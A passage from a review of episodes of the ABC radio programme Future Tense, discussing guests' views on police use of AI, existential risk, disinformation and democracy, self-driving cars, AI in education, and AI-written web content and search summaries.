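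The second was on police use of AI. The guests were Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University; Philip Lukens, a former police chief from Alliance, Nebraska; and two Australian researchers, Nick Evans and Terry Goldsworthy. Their message was that police forces need to work out when and why to use AI, and to keep it under proper human oversight. This is sensible but leaves open the difficult question of what counts as proper, since an officer who approves whatever a system recommends is also providing human oversight. All four guests came from policing or universities. Someone from a civil liberties group, or someone police had wrongly identified using AI, might have pressed them on this.

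In September, S. J. Beard, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, discussed existential risks, those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. ABC's *Existential hope vs Existential Fear* (2025) gives nuclear war, an uninhabitable planet and an "AI-induced apocalypse" as examples. Beard argued for "existential hope", a way of facing such dangers without doom and despair. One practical argument for this is that people who believe disaster is certain have little reason to try to prevent it. However, a hopeful tone can make a serious risk sound smaller than it is.

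The other guest was Neil Selwyn, an education researcher at Monash University in Melbourne, who called for "digital degrowth", meaning freeing the online world from consumer capitalism. Like Funnell, Selwyn blamed commercial interests for the trouble, but he wanted a much more radical remedy than anything Funnell had suggested in public.

In October, Future Tense broadcast an update on self-driving cars, which had gone through a wave of hype well before AI did. It covered how advanced the cars were, whether people wanted them, and what drivers thought of the assistance features in ordinary new cars. Some drivers did not like a car telling them how to drive. Guests included Michael Milford, who directs a robotics centre at Queensland University of Technology, and Sönke Iwersen, a German journalist and co-author of a book on Tesla.

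A week later, three guests gave their views on digital technology and democracy, which the ABC summarised separately. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that societies must tackle disinformation at the level of groups, not individuals. John Tasioulas, an Oxford ethicist, said that big technology companies can corrupt modern representative democracy too easily. Marcus Beard, a disinformation specialist, introduced the term "slopaganda" for propaganda made from cheap AI-generated material.

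Farrell's argument challenges Funnell's view of the problem. Funnell worried that platforms take decisions away from users, which suggests that the remedy is to give those decisions back. If Farrell is right, that would not be enough to counter disinformation, because people who choose freely may still choose the same sources as the rest of their group and mislead one another.

The November episode on learning marked three years since ChatGPT's release. The ABC reported that academic assessment had been in upheaval ever since, as it had forecast in February 2023. Four professors of education discussed how to assess students now and whether AI could do more than help them cheat: Selwyn again, his Monash colleague Dragan Gasevic, Rupert Wegerif of Cambridge and Phillip Dawson of Deakin University. According to the ABC, a growing number of researchers in the field thought the real task was to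 promote critical thinking and make sure students learn how to learn. This is difficult because students have to practise thinking to get better at it, and a chatbot makes the practice easy to skip.

The last episode before the retrospective, in early December, was partly about how many of the articles on the internet are written by AI. Megan Morrone, technology editor of the American news site Axios, was a guest, and the programme gave a figure from the latest research. Any such figure is rough, because AI-detection software makes mistakes and many writers now use AI for part of an article. The episode also looked at why Google was moving from its established search results towards AI-written summaries. That change bears directly on what Funnell had said about agency three years earlier, because a summary makes much of the decision about which sources to open and believe, a decision that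 readers make themselves when given a page of links.
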